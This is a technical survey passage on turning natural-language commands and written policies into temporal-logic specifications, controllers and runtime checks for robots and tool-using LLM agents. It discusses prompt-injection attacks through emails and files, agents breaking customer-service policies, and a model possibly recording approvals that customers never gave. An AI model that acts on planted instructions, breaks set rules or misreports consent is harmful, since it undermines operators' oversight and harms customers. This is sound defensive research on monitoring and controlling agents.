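An equivalence checker should compare each translated formula with the reference formula, because comparing their text would mark many correct translations as wrong. The test commands must also stay out of the examples in the prompt. Andresel and colleagues found that 15 of the 36 sentences in a benchmark had the same structure as examples in their system's store. After they removed the overlapping examples, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 50.0%. Saha and colleagues found that 76% of one dataset's test pairs also appeared in its training data.

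A small test leaves considerable uncertainty. If 86 of 90 translations are right, the measured accuracy is 95.6%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true accuracy, where *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of commands and *z* = 1.96:

```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with p = 86/90 and n = 90:   0.937 ± 0.046
```

The true accuracy could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the developers would need about 300 commands in a row without an error.

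Even a high accuracy per command leaves a substantial risk of error over a day's work. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91% of the formulas right on Schön and colleagues' Open APs test. If ten commands are independent and each has a 91% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all ten are right is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. For the two ends of the interval above, the results are 31% and 82%. Real commands are not fully independent. A user who repeats a mistranslated command every morning gets the same wrong formula each time, and one who gives only simple commands may never see an error.

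## What the planner's or checker's guarantee covers

A solver can prove that a controller, the program that chooses a robot's next move, always satisfies a formula. The proof is about a model of the robot and its surroundings, so it carries over to the real building only under certain conditions:

- If the formula means what the user meant,
- and each symbol is true exactly when the thing it stands for is true,
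- and the model includes everything that the robot and its surroundings can do,
- then every run that the controller allows is one that the user asked for.

The solver itself proves only that every run in the model satisfies the formula. Somebody has to establish the three conditions in other ways.

The tools differ in how many runs their guarantees cover. A PDDL planner's guarantee covers the single run that its plan produces, and assumes that only the robot changes anything. A model checker either confirms that all runs of an existing system satisfy the formula or returns one that doesn't. Controller synthesis builds a controller that satisfies the formula for every behavior of the surroundings that the model allows.

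### From a formula to a controller

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, put a language model in front of controller synthesis. Their system works as follows:

1. The software replaces the robot's continuous range of positions with finitely many states, such as the cells of a grid laid over the floor.
2. The language model translates the command into LTL. A fixed program turns the formula back into English, and the user confirms it.
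3. Spot converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run one state at a time and keeps track of what the formula still requires.
4. The software combines the two into pairs, each made of a cell and an automaton state.
5. It searches these pairs for a strategy, which assigns a move to every pair from which the robot is certain to succeed.

The grid must account for every move the robot might make. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), the software lists every cell that the robot might reach from any point in its current cell with a given input. The list usually contains too many cells, which is safe because a controller that works for all of them also works for the one the robot actually reaches. But if the list omits a cell that the robot could reach, the proof is worthless.

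The number of cells grows quickly. A floor of 20 by 10 metres in 10-centimetre squares, with 36 possible headings, gives 720,000 cells. A robot arm with six joints, each divided into steps of 5 degrees, gives about 139 billion. *Dionysos.jl* (2024), which introduces the toolbox that both systems use, attributes the method's lack of success so far, particularly in robotics, to such limits of scale.

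For the corridor clause with the strong until, ¬in_corridor U alarm_off, the automaton has three states:

| Current state | Alarm off | Alarm on, robot elsewhere | Alarm on, robot in corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Released | Waiting | Broken |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Only "released" is accepting for the strong until, but "waiting" is also accepting for the weak until, so a robot that waits forever satisfies the weak until.

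In a simple model, the building has four rooms, the alarm is on or off, and the robot has the sample or doesn't. That makes 16 states, or 48 pairs with this automaton. The full command needs a larger automaton, which also tracks the errand. To find a strategy, the solver starts with the set of pairs in which the task is complete. It then adds every pair from which the robot has a move that can lead only to pairs already in the set, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The result is called the winning set. Formulas that require something again and again need a nested version of this search.

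Bayat and colleagues' software handles only formulas whose automaton is deterministic, meaning that each combination of state and input leads to exactly one next state. Some ordinary commands, such as "Go to the lab and stay there" (F G in_lab), have no deterministic Büchi automaton.

### Translation and control scores

To test translation, Bayat and colleagues used Spot to generate random formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions. A fixed program wrote each formula in English, and three language models paraphrased the results, producing 5,900 sentences. Bayat and colleagues also adapted the benchmark to a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that drives among coloured regions.

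| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Correct formulas with placeholders, Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 68.98% |
| Translation | Correct formulas for the vehicle's regions, Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.37% |
| Control | Correct, supported formulas for which the solver found a non-empty winning set | 97.27% |
| Control | Resulting controllers that satisfied their formula | 100% |

The theory predicts the 100% result, so that result tests the control software and not the language model. Multiplying 48.37% by 97.27% gives about 47% as an estimate of how often a sentence would lead to a controller for the right task. The estimate is rough because the control test left out formulas that the software doesn't support. Even when the winning set is non-empty, the guarantee applies only if the vehicle starts inside it.

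The sentences are much stranger than most commands. One requires a robot in the green region to always stay in the yellow region. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while sentence length mattered less. Newer models do somewhat better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74% on the Unseen Patterns test, which Schön and colleagues drew from Bayat and colleagues' colour sentences.

### A rule that every run satisfies

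Suppose an electrician connects `alarm_off` to a terminal that always reads "true". The formula ¬in_corridor U alarm_off then holds from moment 0, whatever the robot does. The "whenever" rule, G (¬alarm_off → ¬in_corridor), also holds, because it applies only while the alarm is on, and the robot's data always show the alarm as off. The robot can drive through the corridor while the alarm is ringing, and its log will contain no violation.

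A rule holds vacuously when part of it makes no difference to the result. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a simple check for rules of the form "whenever A, then B". The model checker tests whether G ¬A also holds. If it does, A never happens, so the rule has no effect. Such checks are standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written tests that usually control AI agents have no equivalent.

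The check examines the model, so it would reveal a model in which the alarm is always off. If the alarm works in the model and only the real signal is stuck, the check would miss the electrician's mistake, and somebody would have to set off the alarm and watch the signal to find it.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) tests recorded runs instead. Its method is meant for controllers that learned by trial and error. In one example, an agent in a small grid world must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square at some point after any visit to an "act" square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, one visiting both squares and the other avoiding "act". Both satisfy the formula for these requirements, but only the first shows that the agent resets when it has to.

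To tell such cases apart, Bacchiani replaces part of the formula with a constant that makes it harder to satisfy. If a successful run still passes, that part did no work. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs in which this happens:

```
V = 1 − Pr( the run fails the harder formula | the run satisfies the original )
```

Replacing ¬in_corridor with "false" in the "whenever" rule leaves G alarm_off, which requires the alarm to stay off for the whole run. If the alarm signal is stuck off, every run still passes this stricter formula, so V is 1 and the ban on the corridor had no effect on the result. If the signal works and the robot waits for the alarm to stop, the stricter formula fails at moment 0, so the ban did affect the result.

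A high score doesn't always mean a fault. The alarm may not have rung during the test, in which case the score is no evidence of what a learned controller would do if it did ring.

### A task that depends on someone else

The alarm is ringing when the command starts, and the robot can't switch it off. In the solver's search, every move the robot can make has at least one possible outcome in which the alarm is still on. The solver therefore never adds a pair with the automaton in "waiting" to the winning set, and it reports that no strategy exists.

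The weak until would help only if there were a second route to the lab. In the building as described, the engineer has to add an assumption that the alarm will stop at some point:

```
F alarm_off → ( F (has_sample ∧ F in_lab) ∧ (¬in_corridor U alarm_off) )
```

The robot now has a strategy, which is to fetch the sample, wait in the storeroom, and leave when the alarm stops. If the alarm never stops, the left side of the formula is false, so the whole formula holds even though nobody gets the sample.

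Such an assumption should cover only things the robot can't influence. If the robot could keep the alarm ringing, perhaps by parking a hot motor under the smoke detector, it could also satisfy the formula by doing so forever.

### A perfect controller for the wrong task

If the translator drops the corridor clause, only F (has_sample ∧ F in_lab) remains. The solver then finds a controller immediately, and every run satisfies the formula, including those that cross the corridor while the alarm rings. The solver finds no controller for the faithful translation without the added assumption.

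The user might notice the missing clause when confirming the English version, but probably won't notice which kind of "until" the formula uses, because Bayat and colleagues' program writes U simply as "holds until". They leave it to future work to measure how much the user's confirmation helps.

### A model that leaves something out

The guarantee can fail when the robot moves differently from its model. If the model has the robot stopping within five centimetres but it slides thirty on a wet floor, it can end up in the corridor even though the controller never sent it there. Wrong labels can also break the guarantee. If the corridor's edge runs through the middle of a grid cell and the software labels the whole cell "not corridor", the rule doesn't cover the part of the corridor inside that cell.

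A language model can introduce such errors when it writes part of the formal model. In the 2025 system, GPT-4o turned a description of a room into code that gives its boundaries, obstacles and targets, and a second call to GPT-4o compared the code with the description. The checking prompt includes an example error in which a room 5 units deep is coded as 8 units deep. A controller built from that code could plan a route through the wall, and its proof would be valid for the larger room. Bayat and colleagues allowed at most two rounds of correction because, in longer exchanges, the checking model sometimes accepted wrong code that looked valid.

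### "Never" and "eventually"

A runtime check that blocks forbidden moves doesn't need a plan or a strategy, but it can't enforce every formula. The relevant distinction is between safety properties ("something bad never happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define the two by what can still happen after a finite part of a run:

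- P is a safety property if every run that violates P reaches a moment after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

| Clause | Kind | When an observer can tell that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬in_corridor | Safety | As soon as the robot enters |
| ¬in_corridor W alarm_off | Safety | As soon as the robot enters before the alarm has ever stopped |
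| F in_lab | Liveness | Never, because the robot could still arrive |
| ¬in_corridor U alarm_off | Both combined | At once for an early entry, never for an alarm that keeps ringing |

The strong until combines the weak until, which is a safety property, with F alarm_off, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. A run that violates P either reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy P, which the safety part rules out, or could still satisfy P at every point but never does, which the liveness part rules out.

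*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a system and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can observe the run so far but not the future. It can stop the robot at the corridor door, before the violation. F in_lab requires the robot to reach the lab eventually, so there is no moment at which stopping the robot would prevent a violation, and stopping it early would guarantee that it never arrives. In Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

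Obeying safety rules isn't enough to make a robot useful, since a robot that never leaves its dock obeys the corridor rule. A low number of violations may only mean that the monitor constantly stops the robot.

Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor. "Deliver the sample within ten minutes" fails at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the monitor stops the robot. A limit of 600 robot steps would be enforceable, because a stopped robot takes no more steps. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the alarm. If the alarm starts while the robot is in the corridor, the "whenever" rule fails, and a monitor could have prevented that only by keeping the robot out of the corridor altogether. The rule about entering is easier to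 enforce because the monitor can block the entry, but it still fails if the alarm starts in the same step as the robot enters.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can suppress actions and insert its own can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. For example, it could hold back a payment until the seller has delivered. This works well for messages and money, but a monitor can't hold back a movement that a robot has already made.

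Monitors also depend on grounding. Schneider's rule "send no messages after reading a file" works only if the monitor detects every way of sending a message, just as `in_corridor` has to cover the back entrance.

### What the solver still contributes

Suppose a translator gets 95% of commands right, and the model of the world, including its sensors, is right for 98% of tasks. With a perfect solver and independent errors, 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of tasks meet all the conditions. If the errors are not independent, the result still lies between 93% and 95%. Halving the translation errors would add about 2.5 points, while replacing a 99% reliable solver with a perfect one would add less than one. Some of the remaining 7% of tasks will still succeed by luck, such as when the translator drops the corridor clause on a day when the alarm is silent.

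The main benefit of using a solver is that it makes no invalid moves of its own. A classical planner normally fails by running out of time or memory, whereas a language model may return a plan that doesn't work.

A solver can also report that a task is impossible. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, gave three models a mission for a school bus. One of the three stops lay behind a school zone that was closed during the whole trip. GPT-4o classified the mission as feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 classified it as possibly feasible. A program that computes which positions the bus can reach correctly rejected all three models' translations of the mission. This was one mission with models from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. In another test, the program identified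 which part of a formula was impossible, and a language model explained the problem to the user.

Choi and colleagues' program checks the parts of a formula separately, and they note that it can miss conflicts between them. For example, the robot can obey a permanent ban on the corridor, and it can reach the lab, but it can't do both. A grid with cells that are too coarse can cause the opposite error. The robot's possible positions after a move may overlap the frame of a narrow door, so the solver reports that no strategy exists although the real robot would fit through.

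Finally, the formula, the labels and the model form a record that engineers can examine after an accident. If somebody finds the robot in the corridor while the alarm is ringing, they can check the logged run against the formula:

| Finding | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The logged run violates the formula | The robot or its surroundings did something that the model excluded, or the control software has a bug |
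| The logged run satisfies the formula, but the log doesn't match what happened | Grounding, such as a stuck alarm signal |
| The log is accurate and the run satisfies the formula | The formula doesn't mean what the user meant |

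## Turning written safety rules into checks on every action

Most of the systems described so far translate each command into a new specification. A language model can also do the translation once, for a small set of standing rules such as a hospital's rules for its delivery robots or a shop's refund policy. People review the result, and a runtime check then applies it to every action a model proposes, whatever the command was.

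One objection to using a model to turn safety rules into checks is that a model able to translate a rule could simply obey it, while a model that misunderstands the rule will write a check that enforces the wrong one.

The usual reply is that translating a rule correctly once is easier than obeying it every time. Engineers can spend a week reviewing twenty formal rules, but they can't review a new formula for every command. A check also returns the same result for the same action and facts, whereas a model that obeys a rule 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of obeying it 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰, if its errors are independent). Agents also read emails, web pages and documents, some of which may contain malicious instructions. These can change the actions the model proposes but not a rule that people fixed beforehand.

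### Standing rules for robots

The rule that the robot may enter the corridor only while the alarm is off is a natural standing rule because it should hold on every errand. In 2024, Yang and colleagues published a safety module that enforces rules of this kind on a robot whose plans come from a language model:

1. A language model translates the rules into LTL, and a program turns the formulas into automata.
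2. The model that plans for the robot proposes an action.
3. The module works out how the action would change the state of each automaton.
4. If the action would break a rule, the module removes it and explains the violation in English, so that the model can propose something else.

With the automaton shown earlier for the corridor clause, the module would block any move that leads from "waiting" to "broken". Yang and colleagues tested the module in a simulated home and on a real robot, and report that the robot followed its rules even when there were many.

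AutoSafeLTL, published in 2025, applies standing rules before the robot has a plan. It tests whether every run that satisfies the formula for a command also satisfies the rules. This is true exactly when no run satisfies

```
task ∧ ¬rules
```

If a program finds such a run, the model receives it as a counterexample and revises the formula. If the formula for the running example lacked its corridor clause, the counterexample would be a run in which the robot crosses the corridor while the alarm rings. None of the finished formulas violated the rules, but the procedure guarantees this, since any formula that fails the test goes back for revision. A contradictory formula passes the test because no run satisfies it, so the system also needs a satisfiability check. Neither check shows that the revised formula still means what the user asked for.

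Some rules are too general to write as a formula until the robot knows its surroundings. "Keep the exits clear" doesn't specify a door, for example. RoboGuard (Ravichandran and others, 2025) has a language model turn general rules into LTL constraints for the current scene, such as a ban on parking in front of a certain door on the robot's map. This model doesn't see the user's command, so a malicious command can't influence the constraints. A program then compares the robot's plan with the constraints and changes the plan where they conflict. In tests with commands designed to cause harm, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%.

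The drawback is that each scene needs new formulas, so people can't review them all in advance. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on long commands that mix harmless and dangerous steps, and found that its constraints could be incomplete or wrong. In one example, it let a robot leave an oven on with the door open. The paper proposes a competing system, RuleGraph, which writes its rules in English and has a language model judge each plan against them. RuleGraph carried out none of the harmful requests in two test sets, with task success rates of 98.6% and 83.5%. A system can therefore achieve a low rate of unsafe plans without temporal logic.

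### From a written policy to a check on tool calls

Software agents act by calling tools, which are functions such as `get_order_details`. The check receives each call as a name and a list of arguments, so it can identify the agent's next action without a camera.

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop under a written policy. One of the shop's rules is that the agent must identify the customer before it does anything else. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write such rules in a small language for their system, AGENT-C. In shortened form:

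```
Before( get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
        f: find_user_id_by_email(email = e),
        output(f) == state(order_owner(o)) )
```

Whenever the agent asks for the details of an order, it must have looked up a customer by email at some earlier point, and that customer must own the order. In first-order logic:

```
∀t:  call(t) = get_order_details(o)
     → ∃t' < t:  call(t') = find_user_id_by_email(e) ∧ output(t') = owner(o)
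```

AGENT-C enforces the rule as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call, for example to read order 17.
2. AGENT-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls. It also looks up any other facts that the rules need, such as the owner of order 17.
3. An SMT solver tests whether the extended record has any continuation that satisfies all the rules.
4. If there is one, the call goes ahead. If not, AGENT-C discards it and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

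`Before` can cause the same confusion as "until" did in the running command. A rule that the robot must read the alarm panel before it enters the corridor would be satisfied by a reading from an hour ago. If the alarm has to be off now, the rule should query the alarm's current state. AGENT-C's language also has an `After` operator, for rules such as "close every file you open". A monitor that only blocks actions can enforce only "never" rules, so the check can't make the agent close the file, but it can record that the session ended with the rule unfulfilled.

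Rules about the order of calls can't easily express that one piece of information influenced another. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore use Datalog, a logic language that comes from database research. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, and links each one to whatever may have influenced it. A policy against leaks might include these lines:

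```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, however many steps back. `HasSecret` works the same way for confidential data. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted and confidential input, so a summary of a public document can still be sent. FORGE assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything in its context. It can therefore block too much, but it is unlikely to miss an influence.

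*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) focuses on errors in the rules themselves. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy document several times, and the system drops those that appear in too few of the samples. An ordinary program then checks the remaining rules against the tool definitions, for instance to see whether their arguments exist and whether their conditions can ever hold, and repairs or rejects those that fail. Checking a tool call against the final rules takes microseconds and doesn't require a language model. The checks use only facts from tool results and the customer's messages, not the agent's claims.

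In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities, generates tests, and uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function fulfils the contract. Because the model writes both the function and the contract, the same misreading can appear in both, and Miculicich and colleagues say that the user still has to check the contract. At runtime, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments, such as the recipients of an email. The function always gives the same verdict on the same arguments, but the model may extract the wrong ones.

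Some policies require an action instead of forbidding one. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a check for a car's voice assistant. The assistant's policy includes closing any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. A language model compiles this rule into a query for the window positions, a threshold, and a template for the missing action. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the assistant proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the check returns the proposal with two calls to add, one to close each of the first two windows. The check also predicts the effect of the proposal itself, so it would flag a proposal to open all the windows to 50% and switch on the air conditioning.

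### Violations and completed tasks

The table compares agents that had the policy only in their prompt with agents that also had a runtime check. The customers in these tests were not trying to misuse the service.

| Check and setting | Agent's model | Violations, prompt only → with check | Tasks completed, prompt only → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C, shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% → 0% of tasks | 76.5% → 80.5% |
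| AGENT-C, airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% → 0% of tasks | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| AGENT-C, shop | Qwen3-32B | 62.3% → 0% of tasks | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| NOMOS, shop | Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% of calls that change data | – |
| NOMOS, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% of calls that change data | – |
| FORGE, shop | Average of three frontier models | – | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| FORGE, airline | Average of three frontier models | – | 74.7% → 81.5% |
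| FORGE, research on drug side effects | GPT-4.1 | 40 → 0 unauthorised queries in 15 runs | 15 → 15 of 15 |

Kamath and colleagues report that AGENT-C conformed 100% in every test to the rules as they wrote them in its language. They also prove that the system can't release a call that breaks those rules, so the result mainly confirms that the software works, like the 100% success of the controllers in Bayat and colleagues' test. It doesn't show that the rules capture the shop's policy.

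The rise in completed tasks is better evidence, because the benchmark's own tests check whether the customer got the right outcome, and a rule that blocked ordinary work would have lowered the score. But the comparison somewhat favours AGENT-C, since a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. An unchecked agent that solved the customer's problem by breaking a rule gets no credit.

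In the NOMOS airline tests, Gemma's policy-violating calls fell from 234 to 3 with the check, while its compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. The check seems to have removed the violations with little effect on other calls. With Llama 3.3 70B, violations fell from 359 to 2, but compliant calls also fell by about half, from 54 to 26. Task success still rose with both models. The violation rates without the check depend on how one rule about asking for confirmation is interpreted. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, Gemma's rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

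FORGE's effect varied by model. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Most of the benefit came from tasks in which the check blocked an action. After a refusal, the agents learned which rule they had broken and still had the written policy in their prompts, so they could often correct the mistake and finish the task.

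The in-car check made less difference. On 30 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the system with the check succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, compared with 60.0% for the competition organisers' baseline. It succeeded in all three attempts on 53.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0%, a difference of one task. It used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2.

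### Whether the model could simply obey

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides a fairly direct test of the objection, because it translated the shop's policy well enough to constrain another model but didn't reliably follow the policy itself. Kamath and colleagues enforced Sonnet's translation, written as AGENT-C rules, on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Conformance and task completion were the same as with hand-written rules. When Sonnet served the shop's customers itself, with the policy in its prompt, it broke the policy in 7% of ordinary tasks. In 17 further tasks, the customers wanted something that the policy forbids, and Sonnet kept to the policy throughout in only 4.

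Sonnet 4.5 is now a year old, and newer models may follow rules more reliably. Palumbo and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, each of which attempted every task four times. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 pairings of model and airline task, and in 72 of the 342 pairings of model and shop task, although some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

The evidence that the check has to be formal is weaker. Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a language model that simply judged, from the same input, whether each action complied with the policy. Without a defence, attackers succeeded in about half or more of their attempts, depending on the agent's model. With either defence, they never succeeded. During VeriGuard's development, the attack success rate had already reached zero before the researchers added the formal proof.

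Agents did complete more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, for example 85.1% against 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.3% against 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But much of this gain may come from telling the agent which rule it has broken, which a judge could also do. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks when VeriGuard stopped a bad call and gave this explanation, but only 44.6% when it stopped the call without one.

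A formal check still has practical advantages over a judge. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, whereas a judge needs a model call for each action. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system that uses a language model to verify each change, the airline tests took 74% longer. A judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written, so it may fail in the same cases as the agent. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 30% of tasks, and the check would miss such an action in 5% of tasks. If the failures are independent, 1.5% of tasks end in a violation (0.30 × 0.05). If all of the check's failures occur in tasks where the agent also fails, 5% of tasks do.

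### When the translated rule is wrong

The other half of the objection, that a misunderstood rule becomes a wrong check, is a real problem. In Yu and colleagues' first attempt, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could get past the first step. Another rule required the customer's consent for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status.

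The program that compares rules with tool definitions found structural faults in 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of the 53 for the shop. In the end, only 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules used an argument that the tool doesn't have.

Some faults in rules appear only in use, so Yu and colleagues replayed their rules on recorded conversations in which an unchecked agent had completed its task. In a domain used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls, so the rule was very likely wrong. The replay needs no language model and takes place before the rule affects a customer. The main advantage of standing rules is that their text is fixed, so engineers can test a wrong rule and correct it once, whereas a model may disobey an instruction in one conversation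 but not in the next.

A wrong rule also does limited damage if the check can only block actions. It may let through something the model was going to do anyway or block legitimate work, but it can't start a harmful action. But stopping can also be harmful. A corridor rule that forbids all movement while the alarm rings would trap a robot in the corridor, perhaps in front of a fire exit. The in-car check is also riskier, since a wrong rule could lead the assistant to close a window on somebody's hand.

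### A new policy for every request

Standing rules suit agents with one job, but a personal assistant has many. A rule that lets it send money for a refund would also let it send money to a thief. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore generate a separate policy for each request. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy might require the agent to read the list of invoices and then allow one payment, to Acme, for an amount on that list.

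Tiffany and colleagues address the objection that using one language model to constrain another is circular. They answer that the model that writes the policy sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an email or web page can't influence it. Writing a policy is also a short, well-defined job, so the model has fewer chances to drift than in a task with dozens of steps. When the user's request refers to instructions kept elsewhere ("do the tasks on my to-do list"), the system waits until the agent has fetched the list and then writes the rest of the policy from it. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence the policy, just as they could influence a human assistant who follows the list.

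On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, agents with a policy completed only one to five fewer tasks than agents without one, depending on the model. Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy would still let the attacker reach their goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

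Nobody reviews these policies before they take effect. When they blocked legitimate work, it was often because the model had guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called the hotel "London Luxury". Sapien also takes the user's request as given, so a vague request leads to a permissive policy. If someone tells the robot to take the sample to the lab and ignore the alarm, a policy based on that request will let it use the corridor, whereas a standing rule will still forbid it. A system could use both, generating a policy for each request within standing rules that people have reviewed.

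### Conditions for added safety

Suppose a forbidden action takes place although a runtime check is in use. Then either the action never reached the check, the check had false facts, it let the action through without reaching a verdict, or the formal rules allowed the action. The rules may allow it because the check can't observe what the written rule is about, or because the translation is wrong. A check therefore adds safety only as far as these conditions hold:

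- The rule concerns events that the check can observe.
- The facts come from trusted records and not from the model's own claims.
- Every relevant action passes through the check.
- The check refuses in doubtful cases.
- People have reviewed the formal rules.

The rule "Ask the customer before changing a booking" shows why it matters where a check gets its facts. For rules like this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's approval. Because the agent calls the tool itself, a model that mistakes "let me think about it" for a yes could apparently record an approval the customer never gave. AGENT-C would then allow the change and count the conversation as fully compliant. NOMOS checks the customer's own messages for approval, which is safer, although a program can misread a message too.

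Safety checks can miss some actions, just as database permissions protect nothing if the translator connects as an administrator. FORGE checks only the channels that its software intercepts, so an agent that can run its own code may be able to open a network connection that FORGE doesn't check. The check must also block actions that violate the rules. When VeriGuard reported violations to the agent but left the decision to it, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with almost none when VeriGuard also blocked the call.

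The systems treat doubtful cases differently. AGENT-C discards a call unless the solver confirms that the rules allow it, so a solver timeout blocks the call. FORGE lets whoever installs it choose the default. The in-car system ignores any check that crashes, so that a faulty check can't block a good answer. Ignoring a crashed check may be reasonable when the rule governs a seat heater, but not when it protects people.

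Palumbo and colleagues recommend that reviewers check that each sentence in the written policy has at least one formal rule, and that each formal rule has a sentence that justifies it. They also use a program to look for rules that contradict or duplicate each other.

### Blocked work and missing rules

Protection against planted instructions can have serious drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to test an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a prompt that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The results below show the effect of adding further defences.

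| Defence, in addition to the repeated request | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model selects the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict policy on information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, policy on the source of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

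The strict policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, which rules out many ordinary tasks. The other FORGE policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. It stops nearly as many attacks and lets the agent complete almost twice as many tasks, so most of the drop in completed tasks comes from the choice of rule rather than from checking itself. The better policy still lost about 21 points on ordinary tasks, so an operator who faces few attacks might prefer the list of permitted tools.

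A banking rule in NOMOS shows why such losses are hard to avoid. The rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number appears only in that file, so the rule blocks the payment. The rule cannot distinguish this number from one that an attacker has planted in a file. On banking tasks without attacks, NOMOS lowered the completion rate from 79.2% to 70.8%, while the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero.

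Other rules can't be stated formally at all. The in-car assistant did best on tasks that tested whether it invented facts or abilities, since a program can look up whether an identifier or a tool exists. It got 70% of these tasks right in all three attempts. For ambiguous requests, the figure was only 40%. A program can confirm that the assistant asked a question and got a yes, but it can't decide whether the request was unclear enough to need a question. Sapien asks a language model narrow yes-or-no questions about such matters, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. This again relies on a judgement that may be wrong, but only for conditions that make the policy stricter, so a mistaken yes can't override the fixed rules.

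An omitted clause is the hardest fault to notice, because the checks don't show that a rule is missing. The agent should therefore keep the full written policy in its prompt, as it did in Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, so that the model may still obey a clause missing from the formal rules. This doesn't help when the policy itself has a gap. In 8 of 288 attacked runs on the banking tasks, NOMOS let the agent make a payment the attacker wanted because the user had paid the recipient before, and the written policy allows such payments.
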